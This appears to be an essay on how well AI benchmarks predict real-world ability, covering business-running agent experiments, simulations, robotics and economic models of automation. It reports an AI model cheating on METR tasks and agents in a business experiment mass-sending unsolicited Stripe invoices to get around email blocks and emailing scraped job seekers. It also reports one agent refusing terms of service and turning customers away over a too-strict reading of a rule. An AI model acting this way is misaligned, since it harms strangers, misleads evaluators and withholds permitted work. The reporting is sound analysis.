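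3. It predicts what a system can do in the world, outside the test.

Deep Blue's victory did measure skill at chess, but it predicted almost nothing else.

Puzzle scores measure abstraction fairly well, since most of o3's right answers on the ConceptARC puzzles relied on the intended rule. They are less reliable when a model has trained on the puzzle format, since tiny networks that have practised only one format can beat far more general models at it. Most benchmarks have this problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be hard for AI. Much of that gain may be real, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone how much came from practice.

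Communication does worse on both criteria. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score in the Turing test without adding to its knowledge, so the score partly measured acting. Developers also train language models to predict human text, which prepares every model for the test from the start.

Neither marker predicts practical success very well. On December 4, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, using a harness that preserved its reasoning. A day later, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported that the same model had run five real businesses and sold nothing.

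### One common factor

Abstraction could still be a good marker if it correlated with other abilities. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain this. Abstract pattern puzzles are among the tests that correlate most strongly with *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores and predicts their performance at work, their education and their health. If AI systems have a similar factor, a model that abstracts well should be good at most other things too.

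Krakauer looked for such a factor, which he calls G, in the scores of AI models released between 2019 and 2025. He had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He then calculated the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are *k* tests and each pair has the same correlation *r*, this sum accounts for a share of

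(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For five unrelated tests the share is 20%, and for five that always agree it is 100%. Krakauer found 90%. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, so he also removed the trend over time. The average correlation was then 0.71 and the share 77%, still well above the usual human figure. An earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac put the share at about 66%.

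The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. On four of the benchmarks, the share dropped from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group contains only four models, and random scores for that many models on four tests would give a share of around 60% on average. Krakauer accepts that the group is too small to confirm a change.

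A common factor is also a statistical summary, and may not correspond to a single ability. Models could show one because developers train them on much the same text and try to raise all the well-known scores at once. When Krakauer removed G, competition mathematics still correlated positively with science, and arithmetic with programming, but the correlations between the two groups were mostly negative. This suggests that the scores reflect at least two kinds of skill.

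The choice of tests is a bigger problem for using abstraction as a marker. All five benchmarks use short text problems with checkable answers, so G doesn't measure abilities that none of them covers. In people, *g* predicts success at work partly because those who take the test also have hands, remember yesterday and can keep at a job for a month. An AI model may lack all of these even if its G is very high.

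### Long tasks in software

Agents come closest to completing long plans in software. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours, which is close to the limit of its tests. METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long.

Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't stand by any of these numbers. The estimates for the newest models are mostly extrapolations, including the 30 to 40 hours that Naam cites from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours.

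A time horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean an agent can replace an employee for 12 hours. METR measures how long tasks take skilled contractors who are new to the project, and someone who knew it well would often be much faster. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: there are no other agents to deal with, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes have few consequences.

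Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous and impossible requests. Benchmark estimates at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times as long. But OpenAI's agents finish about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Their success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer, so many of the failures probably have a cause other than length, such as missing context.

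Work that lasts weeks demands much greater reliability. If each day's work depended on the day before, an agent would need a 96.6% chance of success each day to have an even chance of completing a month of about 20 working days without a failure. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes could finish with a lower daily success rate.

Agents may also get less out of a large budget than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that human volunteers had needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% of extra speed. The models could spend up to $10,000 a run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. They were better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,300. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and the agents started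 from a version that volunteers had already improved many times, so the easy gains had already been made. The test predates the models released in the autumn.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Running a business combines planning with persuading strangers to pay. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI in real commerce, had three models start five businesses each on November 30, 2026. Each business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

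| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Ranking them by profit favours a model that does very little. One of Astra's businesses had the smallest loss, $18, and no customers. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service and sent 21 requests for human help. It also turned customers away because it interpreted the 24-hour rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 did at least find things people wanted, mainly funeral programmes and energy reports for builders.

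Human founders would probably also have lost money in their first 77 hours, but Andon Labs had no human group for comparison. A rough substitute is Faisal's figure that businesses run by people typically turn about 4% of clicks on their advertisements into sales. Fable's rate was 1.7%. Its five businesses spent $1,711 and took in $698, a loss of $1,013. At a 4% rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, so Fable would still have lost about $70 even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. The test is therefore decent evidence that Fable sells less well than people do, but its failure to make a profit in three days means little.

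The ban on unsolicited messages also closed off a common way to find first customers. An earlier experiment without such a ban went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers.

Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, offered to check people's software for faults. When email providers blocked its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe would email the invoices itself. It had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate way to sell. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in invoices and wrote to hundreds of job seekers whose addresses it had found on a public forum. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices. Most of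 the other agents chose to sleep most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break.

These agents had plenty of ideas and wrote fluent messages. Qwen's plan was even somewhat ingenious, since putting an advertisement in an invoice could get around an email limit. But the plan showed bad judgement about what strangers would accept, and the damage to a real company's reputation would have outlasted the experiment.

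Andon Labs has also tried a longer test. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop that the company rents for $7,500 a month on a three-year lease. Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and put it in charge of the shop and its human staff. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months.

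Rent alone comes to $30,000 over four months, and plenty of new shops run by people lose money for longer than that. Luna's individual decisions are more informative than the total, because more time would not make the bad ones good. It approved every request for time off, including some last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. It posted one employee's salary in a channel that the others could read, and it offered a worker an advance through a payment app where it had no account.

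### Judgement when feedback is late

Programmers can usually run a program and see within minutes whether it works. But a manager who cuts spending on customer support may save money for months before customers leave. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests how agents handle such delayed consequences by having them run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers.

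The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It pays costs immediately but receives revenue later. It never sees how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it must infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales records. Competitors improve and customers' tastes change during the run. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

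Each of 16 models played three times. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple rule that kept prices fixed, focused on a few customer groups and adjusted capacity to recent use.

| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | $15.76 million | none reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
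| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |

The other 12 models did worse than Qwen, and four of them went bankrupt every time. Chen and colleagues estimate very roughly that perfect play would earn $2.2 billion.

The rule had an advantage, though, because the researchers tried many versions of it in the simulation and reported the best one, while each model started every run with no experience of the company. The exact figures also changed after publication. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gives the results first published in June, in which Fable 5 reached $47.15 million and three models beat the rule. Chen and colleagues later replaced those figures, and Claude Opus 4.8's result fell from $27.8 million to $2.4 million and GPT-5.5's from $21.3 million to $33,000. In both versions, only three models ended with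 more than they started with, and the same model could do very well in one run and fail in the next.

The better players seemed to understand the company better. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 predicted their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three of the weaker models, and spent more of their advertising money on the channels that worked. Opus 4.7 soon resorted to cutting costs and waiting, and in its best run it survived this way but lost nearly all its money.

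Late feedback was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers shortened the test to 50 days, no model ended with a profit. Fifty days may be too short for a company with no customers to earn back its costs, although GPT-5.5 did so in the June version. Removing the competitor made the 500-day task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a changing market probably matters as much as delay.

A different simulation gave a similar result. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a start-up for a simulated year, choosing contracts and managing staff while some clients acted in bad faith. Three models consistently ended with more than the initial $200,000. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with an average of $1.27 million. A typical mistake was taking on too many projects at once.

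### Learning that lasts

A person who runs a shop for a year becomes a better shopkeeper. But a language model's weights normally don't change while it works, so anything it learns on the job has to go into notes that it reads later.

At the start of each simulated week, CEO-Bench deletes the record of what the agent has done and keeps only the agent's instructions and a memory file it writes itself. This happens about 70 times over the 500-day run, and the agent loses any lesson it did not write down. Fable 5 used the file to plan for several possible futures and was still revising its strategy late in the run.

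Notes work less well for the many small things that employees pick up without noticing. Kaia Rivera, who opens the San Francisco shop each morning, told the New York Times that Luna "forgets things" and that she has to direct her boss more than she would in a normal job. Luna may have had the information in its records and failed to look it up.

None of these experiments isolates lasting learning. Researchers could isolate it by having an agent run the same company twice, with and without its notes from an earlier run. If the notes also helped in a market with different customers, the agent would have learned something about business, rather than only what works for one company. The researchers chose the simple rule after seeing the results of many versions, so its success suggests how much experience might help.

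### Bodily skill

Much of the world's work involves moving things. On November 25, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a benchmark in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while separate software kept the robot balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it was tested in new rooms and lighting.

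GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks. It played a toy piano and used an abacus without a mistake. All nine models could walk the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms.

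Some of the failures come from the control software. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, the company Robocurve let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With Astra's weights unchanged, its success at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 in 10 attempts to 10 in 10, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. That is still slow for this task, and better software for sending commands doesn't by itself solve the problem of how hard to grip a plate.

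Other tests show the same split between knowledge and dexterity. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra owed its lead to tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled to insert tubes into a rack, and the best specialised models did this better. Astra also has to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, so it can't react if something slips.

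Specialised robots are further along. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that humanoids made by the company Figure succeeded in 56% of their attempts to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. An earlier Figure robot, doing one repetitive job behind safety barriers at a BMW factory, moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour.

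Robots usually learn such skills from far more examples than a person needs. In the usual method, described in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, someone steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. Robots have learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter this way using only cameras, which surprised a roboticist who had expected them to need a sense of touch.

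Spectacular movement is a poor guide to this kind of skill. In 2026, a robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. But picking up a can of Coke can still be very difficult for a robot, the robotics entrepreneur Karol Hausman says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). The most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes at most. Rebuilding a car engine takes hours, and a robot doing it would have to remember which bolts it had tightened.

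## What an economy run by machines would require

Machines could not run an economy just by being good at most tasks, because most products depend on many tasks. Suppose a bakery has a machine that makes dough for a thousand loaves an hour but relies on one person to load the oven. The bakery can sell no more loaves than that person can load. Loading is a bottleneck task, one that machines cannot yet do and that limits how much the rest of the bakery can produce.

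### A limit set by human work

A simple formula shows how strict the limit can be:

output = 2AH / (A + H)

Here A is the amount of machine work and H is the amount of human work, which some tasks need. Suppose H stays at 1, since the number of workers changes slowly. Output is then 1 when A is 1, about 1.8 when A is 10, and about 1.98 when A is 100, and it stays below 2 however large A gets.

Most of the income goes to human workers. In a competitive market, a unit of work earns what one more unit would add to output. For human work this is 2A² / (A + 1)², which makes the human share of income A / (A + 1). As the amount of machine work, A, rises from 1 to 10 to 100, the human share rises from 50% to 91% to 99%. Machine work becomes so plentiful that an extra unit adds almost nothing to output. The machine owners' total income would fall from 0.5 to 0.02, even though they had a hundred times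 as many machines.

Now suppose machines learn to do the last human task, and a unit of machine work is as good as a unit of human work everywhere. The formula becomes

output = (A + H) / 2

Each extra unit of machine work now adds 0.5, no matter how many are already in use, so output no longer has a limit. A unit of human work also adds 0.5. Nobody will pay a person more than that when a machine does the same work for 0.5, so the cost of machines caps wages.

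| Machine work | Output while people are needed | Human pay | Human share | Output when machines can do everything | Human pay | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% | 5.50 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% | 50.50 | 0.50 | 1% |

With 100 units of machine work, automating the last task multiplies output by about 25 and cuts human pay by three-quarters. So high wages before full automation may not last. A real economy would probably change less suddenly, because machines would take over tasks one at a time.

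### Whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty

Both formulas are special cases of a model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The model divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding numbers needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, though people find it easy. Each year machines can do harder tasks. If there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be, which is plausible because a brain can do only so much computation, machines will eventually be able to do them all. If there is no limit, some work will always be left for people.

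Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. In one, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they did over the past century. In another, machines can do everything within 20 years. Output growth eventually reaches 18% a year, but wages rise only slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three.

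In the fourth case, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but the rest are hard to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has produced enough machines to make human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation, and they can fall even if some tasks always need people. With the model's settings, long-run wage growth is as follows:

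| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | 0% |

Faster automation helps workers up to a point, because it puts plentiful machines to use on more tasks. Beyond that point, too many people compete for the remaining tasks.

Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh added to their model a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, which received 10% of income. Wages then peaked after about 10 years, even with slow automation. But if custom keeps jobs such as judge and priest for humans even when machines could do them, there may be enough of those jobs to keep wages rising.

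These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The figures of 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, and nobody has measured how difficulty is distributed across all human tasks.

### Essential and optional work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any kind of work, including therapy and physical work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. But he does not conclude that machines will do everything. He distinguishes work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, perhaps crafts and hospitality, that can stay at its present level without holding back growth.

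In his model, machines eventually do all the essential kinds of work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit everything else. People may keep some supplementary work if the computing power to replace them is more useful elsewhere. Output then grows as fast as computing power. If machines also do the research, its growth rate is

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

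where β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and computing power grows by 30% a year, output grows by 40%. This is extremely fast but steady, so Restrepo does not expect an explosion. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect something similar, with growth rising towards the historical pace of improvement in computing, 20% to 30% a year.

Wages do not keep up with the growth of the economy. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant could earn $40,000 a year elsewhere, no employer will pay an accountant more than that. As computing power grows, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

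Building enough computers to match every human brain could take a long time. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers at about 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. By this measure, the computers matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Their total capacity would have to double between 16 and 23 times to match eight billion. But machines may need much less computation than a brain does for many jobs, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

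Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But "before AGI" in the proof means an economy in which computers do no work at all, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large fall in pay as tasks are automated. In the worked example, pay falls from 1.96 to 0.5 when the last task is automated, and the theorem still holds because people without machines would also earn 0.5. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, since people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy.

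### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones expects AI to transform the economy, but slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his historical argument. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person still grows at roughly 2% a year, its average since 1870. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only when machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest. He adds that harm may come sooner, because damaging a single weak link can have serious consequences.

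Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy. Output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily firms can use more of one kind of work in place of another. The worked example has a σ of 0.5. When A is 1, machines account for half of the economy, and the formula gives a factor of 2, which is the example's ceiling. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%.

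Jones and Tonetti put work that can be done remotely on a computer at a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity at this work would raise output by about 19%. The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5 and 238% if it were 0.75, and there would be no limit if σ were 1 or more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

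These calculations leave the other tasks unchanged. In the full model, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If past trends in American business continue, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity at the others would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

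The dates are much less certain than the idea. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The forecasts have also changed between versions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports their fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040, but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than they allow.

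### A modest estimate for ten years

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, estimated in Fortune (2024) that AI could meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within a decade. He ruled out construction and other work that deals with the physical world, and jobs such as psychiatry in which social contact is central.

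The rest of Acemoglu's method is close to multiplying two numbers, the share of the economy affected and the average saving on those tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports Acemoglu's estimate as a productivity gain of roughly 0.55% over the decade, which implies an average saving of about 12%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate for total output higher, at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, also predicts that the gap between income from capital and income from work will widen.

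Small changes in such inputs change the estimate a lot. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. Acemoglu's figure for the share of tasks also predates agents that can finish software work that takes a person a day. His method is of little use for estimating the effects of full automation, because it adds up savings on separate tasks and doesn't account for the removal of the last bottleneck.

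### Evidence that would count against each view

| Position | Growth | Wages | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, if machines can reach every task | Up to 18% a year | Collapse before automation is complete | Machines do nearly everything, and typical pay still rises with output |
| Restrepo | As fast as computing power, or faster | Stop rising with output | Some essential work resists automation however much computing power is available |
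| Jones and Tonetti | 2.5% a year by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 | Rise with output while people do essential tasks | Growth far above 10% while people still do much of the essential work |
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 percentage points a year from AI | Fall behind income from capital | AI raises productivity by much more than 0.55% within the decade |

Acemoglu's estimate is the easiest to test. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. He doubts that AI was the only initial cause, because growth picked up when investment in AI was still quite small. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), Imas at first found no effect in the national figures, but he changed his mind in March after a large upward revision. If AI contributed even 0.1 percentage points a year, it would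 exceed Acemoglu's total for the decade within six years.

The forecast at the other extreme can also be tested early. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026) contrasts Acemoglu with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who projects growth of 10% to 20% a year. At those rates the economy would be between 2.6 and 6.2 times as large after a decade. No current figures are close to those rates. Restrepo's predictions are much harder to test, because they describe where the economy ends up and set no date.

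### The knowledge problem

Machines that could do every task would still have to know which tasks were worth doing. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could know this. The knowledge is scattered among millions of people, it changes daily, and much of it is never written down. For example, a shipper knows which vessel is about to leave half empty, and a factory worker may hear that a press needs oil without being able to describe the sound.

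Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. Hayek's example was tin. Suppose five firms each want a tonne, which would save them $50,000, $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 compared with the next best material. If four tonnes are for sale, a price of $15,000 leaves out only the fifth firm. If a mine closes and only three tonnes are left, the price rises above $20,000 and the fourth firm switches to its next best material. It doesn't need to hear about the mine, and nobody else needs to know what tin is worth to it. A planner who asked the firms would have trouble getting honest answers, since each firm could improve its chances of getting tin by exaggerating.

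A price is an abstraction. It leaves out why tin is scarce and who else wants it, and keeps the one number that a buyer needs. Machines that are better at abstraction could solve part of Hayek's problem. Given the data, they could work out far larger plans than anyone could in 1945. They could also learn some unspoken knowledge from recordings, much as robots have learned to insert keys by copying people. A system with a microphone might learn to recognise the sound the press makes when it needs oil.

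Abstraction only works on information that a system already has. If nobody has recorded that a ship is half empty, a better theory of shipping won't reveal it. A planner would need sensors nearly everywhere, and people would have to accept them. Some information doesn't exist until people make a choice. Shoppers may sincerely say they would pay more for organic milk and then buy the cheaper kind, and a company may learn whether anyone wants a new product only by selling it. Honesty is another difficulty, because firms could use AI to exaggerate more convincingly as well as to catch each other exaggerating.

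Hayek's argument would be somewhat weaker if machines took over production. Machines can copy their records to each other, so what the worker knew about the press would be in a file that any other machine could read. But knowledge of what people want would still be scattered among them.

### One planner or many agents

Hayek objected to central planning, but an economy run by machines need not have a central planner. Each household and firm could have its own agent, which would use local knowledge to bid and negotiate. Prices would then form much as they do now. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most agents to represent particular people or groups, and to cooperate or compete depending on whether those people's interests conflict.

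A market run by AI agents could fail in a new way if many of the agents used the same model. Prices are informative partly because buyers and sellers make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If half the buyers of copper rely on one model and it misreads a report about a mine, their demand will shift in the same direction at once. A market with millions of agents but only three or four underlying models may contain much less independent judgement than the number of agents suggests.

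Growiec and Prettner doubt that many competing systems would stay in balance. Software can be copied perfectly onto any available hardware, so a system with a small lead could use that lead to get more computing power and eventually dominate the others. This assumes that neither governments nor rivals stop the leader from getting the hardware. A dominant system would then face Hayek's problem itself, and might deal with it by having its copies trade with each other at internal prices, as divisions of some large companies do.

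Companies already plan internally and trade with everyone else. If AI makes planning cheaper, companies may be able to grow larger before their managers lose track of what is happening. Economists don't know how much larger. The AI agents that have run small businesses so far have mostly lost money, and we can learn little from them about planning on a large scale.

### Young workers and Google's code

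If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, the effect would probably appear first among young workers, who do much of the routine work in offices. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

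The Stanford and French results would fit a situation in which AI could do beginners' tasks but experienced people were still needed for the rest. But an ordinary slowdown could look similar, because firms short of money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The Canadian result makes this explanation more plausible. Measures of exposure also estimate which tasks AI could do, and firms may not be using AI for those tasks. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* treats all early findings as weak signals, since earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

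Software companies are further ahead, and their experience fits the idea of bottlenecks fairly well. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

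Human time spent per change would be a better measure of the bottleneck than the share of changes that people steer (88%), because steering might take a minute or a day. If each of those changes took as much human time as before, the same staff could handle only 14% more changes, but they could handle more than 11 times as many if each took a tenth as much.

### Forecasts of ability and of full automation

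In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when it would be possible to fully automate every occupation. Although the questions sound similar, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation.

The 69-year gap is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task, it should be possible to automate every occupation at the same time. Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents think of trust, responsibility and the law, or of particular jobs that are hard to imagine without a person. The survey is now mainly a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

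Forecasts from 2026 are further apart than the evidence alone can explain. In November, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel expects superhuman AI in about 2028. Growiec and Prettner, who define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, cite an April median forecast of 2032 from the forecasting site Metaculus.

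The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates when it asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which may explain part of the difference. The question also required success in every such occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date.

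None of these 2026 forecasts gives a date for machines actually doing every job. That would also require enough computing power and robots, costs below human wages, and laws that allow it. In Restrepo's model it might never happen, because people could keep supplementary work indefinitely while machines ran everything growth depended on.

Society could also reserve some decisions for people. If every large loan or change to the power grid needed a person's approval, approval would be a bottleneck task even if machines could do it better. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to weaken such rules, because a firm or country that waited for people to decide would fall behind one that did not.

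## From better machines to machines in control

A law that requires human approval for large loans works only while the person approving them could really say no. Here, a party controls a system when it decides the system's course and, for everyone else, the sacrifice needed to overrule a decision (*c*) is greater than the most they would accept (*b*). Control can therefore pass from one party to another without any change in the law, if *c* rises or *b* falls.

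### Five test cases

An airliner's autopilot continually adjusts the plane's path, but people still control the flight because the airline chooses the destination and a pilot can disconnect the autopilot. An off switch is not always enough, though. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed down the noses of two planes because of faulty sensor readings, and 346 people died. The second crew cut power to the program's motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. The program controlled the plane for a few minutes even though all it did was correct an angle, so a machine does not need much intelligence to be in control.

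Overruling a machine is more disruptive the longer people have to do without it. A trading algorithm decides what to buy and sell, but its owner can switch it off. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes and lost more than $400 million. Staff could have stopped it with little disruption if they had known what was wrong. An exchange can also shut out all the algorithms in a market for an hour with little disruption, but if no human dealers were left, shutting them out for a year would mean having no market.

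Albania's AI minister, Diella, has little power despite its title. Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, an avatar that began as a virtual assistant on a government website, in September 2025. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, according to the Greek news site Reporter. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, whose job was to process data quickly. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* also reports that officials would not leave procurement to Diella alone.

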